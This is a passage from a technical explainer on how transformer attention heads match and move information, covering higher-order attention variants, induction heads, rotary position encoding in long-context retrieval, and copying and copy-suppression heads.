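A related problem has a proven limit that holds for any depth. In this problem, each token lists all the connections of one node in a network, and the model has to find nodes that lie on a directed triangle. To solve it, $d\,p\,H\,D$ must grow at least as fast as $N/\log^2 N$, even if the attention scores can use the connections between two nodes directly.

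### Scoring three tokens at once

Some researchers have changed the match score itself. Third-order attention compares the query at position $i$ with every pair of positions $j$ and $\ell$:

$$s_{ij\ell} = \sum_r q_{ir}\, k_{jr}\, k'_{\ell r},$$

where $k$ and $k'$ come from two different key matrices. Softmax runs over all pairs, and each pair contributes the entrywise product of two value vectors. One such head of width 5 solves Match3. The expression $\cos(a+b+c)$ expands into four products of three sines or cosines, which take up four dimensions, and the fifth is for the blank token. But the head has to compute $N^3$ scores instead of $N^2$, which means a billion instead of a million for 1,000 tokens.

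Kozachinskiy and colleagues proposed a cheaper score, which they call Strassen attention after a fast method of multiplying matrices. It adds up three ordinary dot products:

$$s_{ij\ell} = \frac{f_i \cdot g_j + g_j \cdot h_\ell + h_\ell \cdot f_i}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a target sum $T$, the expression $-(x_i + x_j + x_\ell - T)^2$ is 0 for triples that sum to $T$ and negative for all others. Its expansion contains no product of more than two of the numbers, so three dot products can represent it. The only multiples of 10 that three numbers between 1 and 9 can sum to are 10 and 20, so two heads, one for each target, are enough for Match3.

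Strassen attention takes less computation because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the sum over all pairs $j$ and $\ell$ becomes a product of three $N \times N$ matrices. Multiplying them takes about $N^{2.37}$ steps in theory, but the algorithm that achieves this is impractical. The methods people use take $N^{2.81}$ or $N^3$ steps.

Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-Attention*, describe a general family that includes all these mechanisms. In one branch of it, tree-attention, the dot products link the tokens without forming a closed loop. The simplest new case leaves out the last term of the Strassen score. The numerator of the head's output is then

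$$\sum_j e^{f_i \cdot g_j}\, v_j \odot \Big( \sum_\ell e^{g_j \cdot h_\ell}\, v'_\ell \Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the scaling is left out. The inner sum doesn't depend on $i$, so the head can compute it once for each $j$ and reuse it. The total cost is proportional to $N^2$, as for ordinary attention.

Tree-attention suits chained lookups. If Sam lives in Toronto and Toronto is in Canada, finding Sam's country requires matching the question to the first fact on "Sam" and the first fact to the second on "Toronto", but not the question directly to the second fact. Longer chains need more terms but still take quadratic time. Match3 is different because the construction above needs all three dot products.

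| Mechanism | Exact cost for $N$ tokens | Successive lookups in one small layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | $N^2$ | 1 |
| Third-order attention | $N^3$ | 2 |
| Strassen attention | $N^{2.37}$ in theory | 2 |
| Tree-attention | $N^2$ | any fixed number |

Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that, at limited precision, third-order and Strassen attention need almost $N$ heads for three successive lookups. They also showed that one can closely approximate tree-attention in only slightly more than linear time if the entries of the queries and keys are much smaller than $\sqrt{\log N}$. With their scaling, this makes the scores much smaller than $\log N$. But in a text of $N$ tokens, a token's score must exceed the others by about $\ln N$ for it to get half the attention, so the fast approximation works only where the head can't single out one token in a long text.

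Claims that faster attention algorithms are impossible have lost some of their support. Most of them assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) describe algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refute the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore the strong version too. The lower bound for Strassen attention relies on a different conjecture, about satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) observes that the new algorithms also refute a similar conjecture for three-variable clauses, but only for formulas with few clauses per variable, which doesn't settle the two-variable case. These results don't provide a faster way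 to compute attention.

### Experiments on triples

Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained one-layer models on Match3, using lists of 30 to 35 numbers and $M = 37$, and on three tasks that combine functions or relations. Third-order and Strassen attention reached high accuracy on all four tasks, and standard attention did clearly worse than Strassen attention on each. Strassen attention took less time to train than third-order attention and learned more steadily on two of the tasks.

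*Beyond Pairwise Attention* (Amiraslani and Gao, 2026) tests HOMA, a design that runs a standard head and a third-order head side by side and merges their outputs with a small feedforward network. The tests used much shorter lists and a single attention layer. The table gives the highest average accuracy on Match3 for widths from 16 to 128.

| Mechanism | 6 numbers | 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 83.5% | 76.1% |
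| Third-order attention only | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| Both, with outputs added | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| HOMA | 99.3% | 92.5% |

Almost every model solved Match2 perfectly, so the difference comes from the third number. But Sanford and colleagues' theorem can't explain it, because a list of six numbers is far too short for their limit to apply. A standard layer could copy all six numbers to one position and let a large feedforward network search them. Amiraslani and Gao left out the usual feedforward network to isolate what attention can do on its own.

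HOMA restricts its third-order part to a small window around each token to stay practical on longer inputs. In protein tasks where HOMA used a window of five positions, standard attention needed up to 52 times as many parameters to match it at predicting local structure. The advantage shrank in the widest models, and the two methods differed little at predicting the brightness of fluorescent proteins.

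Protein models already use operations on triples. Models in the style of AlphaFold3 keep a vector for every pair of building blocks and update it by going through every possible third one, which takes cubic time. They do this both by attention and by a simpler sum of products. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan et al., 2025) removes the attention over triples and keeps the sum of products. Accuracy stayed about the same, training took 34% less compute, and predictions for long sequences were up to four times faster. An ordinary transformer without pair updates did worse for the same training time. This suggests that operations on triples are useful for this problem and work without a softmax.

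### How a second layer combines matches

Language models mostly use standard attention, and they get round the limits of a single match by using several layers. An earlier head writes information about one token into the residual stream of another, and a later head matches on it. Suppose an earlier head attends from each position $j$ to the token before it and adds $W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{j-1}$ to the stream. Without the scaling, a later head's score is then

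$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\left(x_j + W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{j-1}\right) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_{j-1}.$$

The second term compares the current token with the token just before position $j$, even though the head attends to $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the key. In Q-composition, it enters through the query.

Induction heads depend on K-composition. If the text after a start marker is "A B C A", the model should predict B next, because B followed A last time. One layer isn't enough. A head at the second A can find the first A, but the causal mask prevents the first A's position from containing anything about B. B's position contains nothing about A until some head copies that information there.

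A head in the first layer therefore copies each token's identity one position forward, and the induction head in the second layer compares the current token with these copies. If a match scores 8 and everything else scores 0, the weights at the second A are as follows.

| Token | Previous token, from layer 1 | Match score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.0003 |
| A | start marker | 0 | 0.0003 |
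| B | A | 8 | 0.999 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.0003 |
| A (current) | C | 0 | 0.0003 |

The head attends to B and sends B's identity to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token. This works even if A was never followed by B in training, because the weights only encode the rule "find the position whose previous token equals the current one". In large models, that previous token can also match the current one in sound or meaning.

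If A has occurred twice before, followed once by B and once by D, the positions of B and D match equally well and the head outputs an even mix of the two. To favor one, it has to match more than one token. Another early head can write into each position the token from two positions back. A position where both preceding tokens match the current text then gets two contributions to its score.

These scores are still sums of pairwise terms, even when four or five tokens are involved. A relation that can't be written as such a sum needs a feedforward network between the layers. Sanford and colleagues give the example of a Match3 variant in which two of the three numbers must be neighbors. The first layer brings each pair of neighbors together, a feedforward network replaces them with their sum, and the second layer runs Match2 on the sums. Two layers, each with one head of width 3, are enough.

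Full Match3 includes no such hint about which numbers to combine, and a list of 1,000 numbers has 499,500 pairs. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language rarely poses this kind of problem. A subject, verb and object are usually close together, and a model can link two of them before adding the third.

### Looking up the result of a lookup

The question about Sam's country is an example of function composition, where $g$ maps people to cities and $h$ maps cities to countries. In the formal version, $g$ and $h$ are functions on the numbers 1 to $n$. The text contains their tables, followed by a number $x$, and the model has to output $h(g(x))$.

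A single layer fails because it forms the query before it has retrieved Sam's city. At the question, the query can encode "Sam" but not "Toronto", which is stored at another position, so the head can find the city but can't yet pick out the right country. It would have to collect the whole table of countries instead. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite an earlier proof that one layer needs almost $n$ heads for this at limited precision. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a small layer fails even with unlimited precision.

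Two layers can solve the problem by Q-composition. A head in the first layer attends from the question to Sam's entry and writes "Toronto" at the question's position. A head in the second layer builds its query from "Toronto", finds the matching entry and sends "Canada". When Chakrabarti and colleagues trained small models on function composition with 51 tokens, a model with two standard layers learned it, but a model with only one didn't. A single layer of tree-attention learned it in far fewer passes through the data, but took about 1.3 times as long to run as standard attention.

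When lookups are chained this way, each further one takes another layer, because a head can't use the output of other heads in its own layer. The lookups must also happen in order, so if a model works out Sam's city only in its last layer, no later head can use it to look up the country. Some long chains need fewer layers because the model can combine neighboring steps in parallel. Sanford and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can simulate a machine with a fixed set of states over $N$ tokens using about $\log N$ layers.

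Other relations may be harder to break down. Kozachinskiy and colleagues consider a table that records which researchers have written papers together, and ask whether each pair of researchers shares a co-author. One layer of Strassen attention can compute this, but a small standard layer can't, and they see no obvious solution with any fixed number of standard layers.

Even where depth makes a solution possible, training may not find it. Amiraslani and Gao trained models to determine whether five nearby bits contained an odd number of ones. Models with standard attention failed to learn the task within the training budget, whether they had one, six or twelve layers, while a one-layer model with HOMA succeeded. The models lacked the usual feedforward networks, so the comparison probably understates what ordinary transformers can learn.

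## How position and distance change what matches

The match scores described so far depend only on what two vectors contain. If those vectors carry no information about position, two copies of a word have identical keys in the first layer, so heads there cannot score the nearer copy higher. They also cannot attend to the previous token regardless of what it is, a step that induction heads rely on. Most current models solve this with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions.

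### Planes that turn at different speeds

Rotary encoding groups the entries of each query and key into pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane, so a head of width 128 has 64 planes. At position $i$, plane $p$ turns by the angle $i\,\omega_p$, where $\omega_p$ is the plane's speed. If the query is at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, the angle between them in that plane changes by $(i-j)\,\omega_p$. The match score becomes

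$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_p a_p\, b_p \cos\big(\omega_p (i-j) + \varphi_p\big).$$

Here $a_p$ and $b_p$ are the lengths of the query and the key in plane $p$, and $\varphi_p$ is the angle between them before rotation. Content determines these three numbers, and position enters only through the distance $i-j$.

The speeds fall from 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token in the fastest plane to almost nothing in the slowest:

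$$\omega_p = B^{-2p/d_k}, \qquad p = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d_k}{2} - 1.$$

The constant $B$, called the base, was 10,000 in the original design and is 500,000 in Llama 3. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that over 32,768 tokens, the fastest plane of a Llama 3 head makes more than 5,215 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

A head with two planes, one turning by 1 radian per token and the other by 0.001 radians, illustrates the effect of rotation speed. The query and key point the same way in both planes before turning, and each plane contributes at most 1 to the score, ignoring scaling.

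| Distance | Fast plane | Slow plane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| 1,002 | −0.99 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

The fast plane separates neighboring positions, but its contribution swings between −1 and 1 throughout the text. The slow plane gives a steady signal that the contents match, but it can't distinguish a distance of 1,000 from one of 1,002. Another key that scores 0 at every distance would score lower than this key at 1,000 and higher at 1,002, although neither token has changed. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal.

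The inventors of rotary encoding assumed queries and keys that start out aligned, as in the table, when they argued that it makes attention fade with distance, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* For random queries and keys, the average score is 0 at every distance. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives that a head's preference for tokens similar to the query over random ones does shrink with distance, so longer texts need a larger $B$. If $B$ is too small, a model may still predict text well but fail to retrieve anything from far back.

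### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

If a head's queries and keys hardly vary from token to token, $a_p$, $b_p$ and $\varphi_p$ are nearly the same for every pair of tokens, and the score depends almost entirely on distance. If training sets each $\varphi_p$ to $-\Delta\,\omega_p$, the cosines become $\cos(\omega_p(i-j-\Delta))$, and they all reach 1 at distance $\Delta$, where the score peaks. At other distances, the cosines of the faster planes take different values and partly cancel. The slow planes do little to sharpen the peak because their cosines barely differ between neighboring distances.

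Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets its largest weight at exactly that distance. In Gemma 7B, they found a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token and one in the last layer that attends to the current token. Such heads mostly use the planes that rotate fastest. Most other heads in the model make little use of these planes.

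A head like this produces a diagonal line on an attention map, so Cheng, Zhang and colleagues call the pattern a slash in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026). They ran Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens and looked for heads that gave the token $\Delta$ positions back an average weight of at least 0.1. All three models had such heads at distances below 5. They also found faint lines at distances over 500 tokens, with average weights around 0.001.

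In the short-distance heads, the queries and keys before rotation varied little. In each model, either the matrix of queries (one row per token) or the matrix of keys was close to rank one, meaning that its rows lay nearly along a single direction. That direction accounted for more than 90% of the sum of squares on average. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with random tokens, most of the heads kept more than half of their average weight at the same distance, and many gained weight. The researchers also stopped some planes from turning, which weakened the pattern most for fast planes and least for slow ones, as the formula predicts.

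Cheng and colleagues traced the nearly constant queries and keys in the first layer to two causes. In Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings share a common component, and the head's query or key matrix picks it out. In Qwen, the biases added to queries and keys are large enough to dominate them. Rotation makes the product of the two biases vary with distance, so biases alone can direct a head to a fixed offset, whereas without rotation the product is a constant that softmax cancels.

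The random-token test shows that the slash pattern hardly depends on the text. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture, but the learned weights still determine which heads have it and at what distance. For a simplified two-layer model, they prove that training produces a head with this pattern if the embeddings share a common component and the speeds meet certain conditions.

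### Far matches use the slow planes

When a head retrieves content from far back, the distance isn't known in advance. Over thousands of tokens, a fast plane could have turned to any angle, so it can't reliably raise the right key's score. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, argued from this that heads for distant retrieval should learn not to use their fast planes. They gave three models questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and removed some of the 128 dimensions in the heads that attended most to the documents.

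| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Without the 32 fastest dimensions | Without the 32 slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 56.5% | 0.6% |

In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) repeated the test with more controls. The model had to find a random five-character passphrase in 4,096 tokens of text. Removing the 32 slowest dimensions from 30 of OLMo-2's retrieval heads, which copy needed tokens from far back, cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. Removing only the 16 slowest cut accuracy to 89%, while the same change in other heads of the same layers had no effect. Five models, including Mistral-7B, showed an effect in the same direction. Its size can't be compared between models because it depends heavily on how many retrieval heads the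 researcher finds and alters.

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured the planes' shares of the score in Mistral-7B, which was trained on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. When a key is that far back, only 15 of a head's 64 planes have turned by less than a radian. In a single document of about 8,000 tokens, those 15 carried 59% of the score between queries and keys 1,000 to 8,000 tokens back, compared with 23% if all planes counted equally.

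Oskin also removed planes from keys more than 1,024 tokens back. When these keys kept only their 15 slowest planes, perplexity rose by about 3% on average over seven documents, and the model still found all 38 codes hidden in the text. When they kept only their 15 fastest, it found none of 30. This failure is weak evidence about content, because the change also removed almost all attention from the sink, which would disrupt the heads anyway. The planes of middling speed mattered more when the text contained similar codes. With three such codes, the model picked the right one in 16 of 16 trials with 22 planes and in 14 of 16 with 15 planes.

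### Moving a key without losing the match

If far matches depend on planes that hardly turn, the exact position of a far key shouldn't matter much. To test this, Oskin hid a seven-digit code in each of 300 documents, labeled it with a word ("the secret code for the … is"), and asked Mistral-7B for the code by that word. Before the model answered, Oskin changed the positions used to rotate the stored keys. One edit gave every far key the same position, and another moved the code to 30,000 tokens back. Across 25 such edits, the model answered all 7,500 questions correctly.

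Within the trained range, only distance zero failed, where the key has the same rotation as the current token. Beyond that range, accuracy was 99.3% at 40,000 tokens, 96.0% at 60,000 and 21.3% at 100,000.

Collapsing the positions left some information about order intact. With every far key at one position, the model still correctly identified which of two far mentions came first in 75% of 40 cases, where guessing would give 50%. Oskin attributes this to heads in the early layers, which copy information between neighboring tokens while those tokens are still near, so a far key already contains traces of the tokens before it.

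The result holds for the task but not for every head. When Oskin shifted far keys by up to 64 tokens, the scores stayed flat in only 391 of Mistral's 1,024 heads. The task also hides only one code, so no wrong key scores nearly as high as the right one, and the theory of Wu and colleagues suggests that distance does harm when the scores are close. Suppose the slow planes give the right key a lead of 2 over a wrong one. The fast planes add a term that behaves over a long text roughly like random noise with standard deviation $U/\sqrt{2}$, where $U$ measures how strongly these planes contribute to the lead. The wrong key then scores higher at about 8% of distances if $U = 2$ and at about 24% if $U = 4$.

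Making the fast planes weaker reduces these reversals, but it also makes neighboring positions harder to tell apart. As a text gets longer, more planes turn often enough to act as noise. Wu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every comparison between two keys has a maximum text length beyond which one of the two problems exceeds a chosen limit. In 49 task settings, the main problem was reversals in reasoning tasks and confusion between neighboring positions in retrieval tasks. Rescaling the fast planes without retraining raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B.

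Even the slowest planes turn eventually, and Barbero and colleagues proved that content matches based on them can't stay reliable in arbitrarily long texts. To fix this, they stopped the slowest planes from turning, which improved models with 2 billion parameters. Some models already rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the remaining dimensions match content the same way at any distance.

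### Shared words and descriptions

The passphrase and the hidden codes each shared a word with the question. Oskin also asked for codes by description, without using any content word from the passage. For example, a question about "the pet" might refer to a passage about "the cat". Each document contained three decoys in the same format, and the models could attend to the whole text. There were 81 questions at each distance, or 82 for the largest model at 128,000 tokens, except that Llama-3.1-8B got only 16 far questions that used a word from the passage.

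| Question and distance of the passage | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | not tested | 17% | 75% |
| Description, far | 7–11% | 9–16% | 0% |
| Shared word, far | 89% | 94% | 94% |

"Far" means 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models. The ranges cover prompts with and without a worked example. For Llama-3.1-8B, the surrounding text also changed between the near and far tests, so distance may not explain all of its decline. The other two models had the same kind of text throughout.

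The models could often work out what the description referred to. When Oskin asked them to name it before giving the code, correct answers rose from 9 to 56 out of 81 for Mistral and from 13 to 61 for Llama-3.1-8B. When Llama-3.1-8B was given the correct name, it answered all 59 questions correctly. So the model could read the far passage, but it didn't find it using a query built from the description.

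The timing of the match also suggests that the model relies on the shared word. In a test with Mistral, Oskin hid the passage from every position in the question before a chosen one. The model gave the right code 75 times out of 81 when the passage became visible just before the shared word, but never when it became visible just after. The later positions evidently couldn't make up for the missed match.

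Distance alone probably doesn't explain why descriptions fail. In a smaller test, Oskin moved the relevant passage to about 8,000 tokens back. Mistral then answered 24 of 25 questions that used the word, but only 1 of 25 that used a description. Oskin didn't move the passage close enough to test whether descriptions would work again at 1,000 tokens.

Oskin regards the failure of far descriptions as the same collapse measured by NoLiMa, a benchmark designed to avoid shared words between the question and the text. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which a model reads that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and has to answer which character has been to Dresden. Experiments by Chiang and Yogatama and by Bayram support the role of the slow planes in more models, but they don't compare words with descriptions. The evidence for that contrast comes from three models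 in two families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and larger or newer models may do better.

### Finding a passage without reading it

A head can attend to the right passage and the model can still fail to use it. Oskin replaced the far keys in Mistral with one synthesized key per word, so all the digits of a code shared a key. Between 70% and 99% of the attention to far tokens still went to the right passage, but the model gave the correct code in 0 of 16 cases.

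The softmax formula suggests why. To copy a code, a head has to pick out one digit at a time, but digits with the same key get nearly the same weight. The head then returns a blend of all the digits, however much attention the passage receives. Oskin concludes that a head needs the tokens in a far passage to have different original keys.

The values can also be a point of failure. When Oskin kept the real keys and synthesized the values, the attention on the right passage was again between 70% and 99%, but the model again read 0 of 16 codes.

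## What an attended token sends

A head can attend to the right passage and still send nothing useful, as Oskin's tests with synthesized keys and values showed. Elhage and colleagues describe attending and sending as completely separable: the attention pattern determines how much the head takes from each token, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it takes. Position $j$ sends position $i$ the vector

$$\alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

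The current position's vector $x_i$ affects what the head receives from token $j$ only through the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, a single number. The query can therefore scale what the head takes from a token but can't otherwise change it. Suppose a head attends to "bank" with a weight of 0.8 from "money" and 0.2 from "river". Both positions receive a vector in the same direction from "bank", but it is four times as long at "money". The head can't send the financial sense to one and the geographical sense to the other. It also can't send a token's vector to one position and the opposite vector to another, because softmax weights are never negative.

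The query still strongly influences the head's total output, because it determines how much each token contributes. When the query is at "river", for example, the head might take most of its content from "boat" instead of "bank".

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment. Run a model once and record every head's attention pattern, then run it again with the recorded patterns held fixed. In the second run, each head is linear. In the worked example with "chicken", "road" and "it", the output at "it" becomes

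$$0.67\, W_{OV}\, x_{\text{chicken}} + 0.24\, W_{OV}\, x_{\text{road}} + 0.09\, W_{OV}\, x_{\text{it}}.$$

Doubling a feature at "chicken" now exactly doubles what that feature contributes. In a normal run, the same change could also alter the match score of "chicken" and therefore all three weights.

Content is also easy to follow through two heads when the attention patterns are fixed. If one head sends content from A to B with a weight of 0.5, and a head in a later layer sends it from B to C with a weight of 0.8, the content arrives at C multiplied by both $W_{OV}$ matrices and with a weight of 0.4. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. These pairs didn't play a significant role in their small two-layer models.

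In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) changed what heads send without changing their queries or keys. They studied four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences like "Mary and John were at the bar, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, the models rank "John" above "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that contribute to this error and replaced their value vectors at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had a different name there. In all four models, the heads' output shifted from "John" towards the new name.

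Some kinds of gated attention can loosen this separation. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each head's gate is a single number, so it changes the amount but not the content. A gate of 0.25 has the same effect as a zero-valued attention sink that takes 75% of the attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) also tests gates with a separate factor for each entry of the output. These gates let the current token change the content, for example by letting "plural" through and blocking "animate".

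### Skip-trigram bugs

In one-layer models without feedforward networks, the separation leads to a characteristic error. For a skip-trigram with earlier token $a$, current token $b$ and next token $c$, a head changes the logit of $c$, the number that the model converts into a probability. The change is a product of two factors:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c).$$

Here $f_1$ is the attention weight from $b$ to $a$, and $f_2$ is the effect of $a$'s content on the logit of $c$. Neither factor depends on both $b$ and $c$.

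Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to "keep" in order to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose it attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.6 from "in" and 0.4 from "at". At full attention, "keep" would add 5 to the logit of "mind" and 4 to the logit of "bay". Multiplying the column of weights by the row of effects gives all four results:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.0 & 2.4 \\ 2.0 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

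| Current token | Weight on "keep" | Change to "mind" | Change to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| at | 0.4 | +2.0 | +1.6 |

The head raises "in mind" and "at bay", but it also raises "in bay" and "at mind". After "at", it even raises "mind" more than "bay". Different numbers wouldn't fix this, because raising both correct phrases requires both weights and both effects to be positive, which makes all four products positive. The second row is always a multiple of the first, so whichever word the head raises more after "in", it also raises more after "at".

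Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models. They think the head is probably still useful overall, since it helps with two common phrases and makes two rare mistakes, but they didn't measure how much harm the mistakes do.

The simplest correction uses the current token's embedding, which also contributes directly to the prediction, so no other head is needed. The embedding can lower "bay" after "in" by 2.4 and "mind" after "at" by 2.0. It does this whether or not "keep" occurs in the text, so the correction only works if the wrong phrase is rare everywhere.

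A second head can make the correction depend on "keep". One head can attend to "keep" only from "in" and raise "mind", while the other attends to it only from "at" and raises "bay". But each further phrase needs another head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes, calls such groups of skip-trigrams "OV-incoherent", meaning that they share an earlier token but the right output depends on the current one. Small models that had to learn more of these skip-trigrams than they had heads spread each one over at least two heads.

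Two heads turn out to be enough for many such skip-trigrams, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). The solution takes the prediction from the current token instead of the earlier one. Applied to "keep", with invented numbers, it works like this:

| Current token | "keep" in the text? | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | yes | "mind" +4 | 0 | "mind" +4 |
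| in | no | "mind" +4 | "mind" −4 | 0 |
| at | yes | "bay" +4 | 0 | "bay" +4 |
| at | no | "bay" +4 | "bay" −4 | 0 |

Head 1 always attends to the current token and predicts the word that would follow if "keep" were present. Head 2 attends to "keep" if it is present and then adds nothing. Otherwise, head 2 also attends to the current token and cancels head 1's output. "Keep" therefore sends no content and works like an attention sink that switches head 2 off. The trained models divided the work less neatly, with each head handling some of the skip-trigrams. All the skip-trigrams in this experiment began with the same token, so it doesn't show how well the method works with many different ones.

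In a full transformer, the feedforward network after the heads can also fix the error. Let $k$ be 1 if a head has brought information about "keep" to the current position, and let $n$ be 1 if the current token is "in". Otherwise, each is 0. A unit that computes $\max(k + n - 1,\, 0)$ outputs 1 only if both are 1, so it can raise the score of "mind" without raising the score of "bay". Elhage and colleagues expected larger models to mask these errors partly but not completely.

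### Copying heads

"Keep" raises the probability of other words, but many heads raise the probability of the attended token itself. To detect such copying, Elhage and colleagues multiplied $W_{OV}$ by the embedding matrix $W_E$ on one side and the matrix $W_U$, which turns residual stream vectors into logits, on the other:

$$C = W_U W_{OV} W_E.$$

Each column of $C$ lists how one attended token would change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The diagonal contains each token's effect on its own logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers summarized it by its eigenvalues. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that the tokens in some group, such as plural words, raise one another's logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the weights.

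The measure isn't proof of copying. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the positive eigenvalues 1 and 3, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the same total as the diagonal, so positive ones only show that tokens raise their own logits on average. Copying can also involve less than a whole token. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with choosing pronouns and verb forms.

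### Copy suppression

A head can also lower the probability of the token it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because it has already occurred. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

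The query of L10H7 encodes the token that the model is about to predict, not the current token. McDougall and colleagues built queries from the directions for predicting each token and compared them with keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the query scored highest with the same token's key. Queries built from the tokens' embeddings matched far less well, so the head isn't simply matching repeated words.

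L10H7 does the reverse of copying. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token lowers its logit enough to place it among the ten most reduced in the vocabulary. On real text, this happened in 78.24% of cases where the head attended strongly. Reversing the sign of $W_{OV}$ would turn L10H7 into a copying head with the same attention pattern.

To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues kept only the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and only the part of each contribution that lowered that token's own logit. This changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect did, so they put the share explained at 76.9%. Most of the unexplained share comes from the limit on what tokens could send, since that limit alone left 81.1% explained, while limiting only which tokens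 could contribute left 95.2%.

McDougall and colleagues report measurements in which L10H7 makes the model less overconfident, but they also write that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident. These statements conflict, so the head's effect on confidence remains unclear. The researchers also leave open why such heads form. Early heads may copy words too readily, and later heads may learn to correct this.

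L10H7 comes after the heads that copy, so their predictions are already in the residual stream and it can use them to attend to the right word. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a simpler case in small models that sort lists. Two heads attend to much the same tokens, but one raises the attended token's logit and the other lowers it. The heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output, and it seems only to adjust the copying head's effect slightly.

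McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models. Copy suppression may also explain why some heads seem to favor facts over false statements in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that one such head, L10H7, may suppress copying in general, which would include copying a true statement from the prompt.

In Pythia, suppression develops later than copying. At its worst point in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 31.7% of the sentences about Mary and John. Dahiya and Blondin traced the head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the finished model. It gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at the low point and 85% a thousand training steps later, when the model was recovering. When they put the head's final weights into the early model, accuracy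 rose to 68.7%. Across three model sizes, the transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final models' average preference for the right name. It replaced all four of the head's matrices, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better matching and how much from better content.

Suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small, later heads made up for part of the loss. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress.

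### Matching by sound, copying as usual

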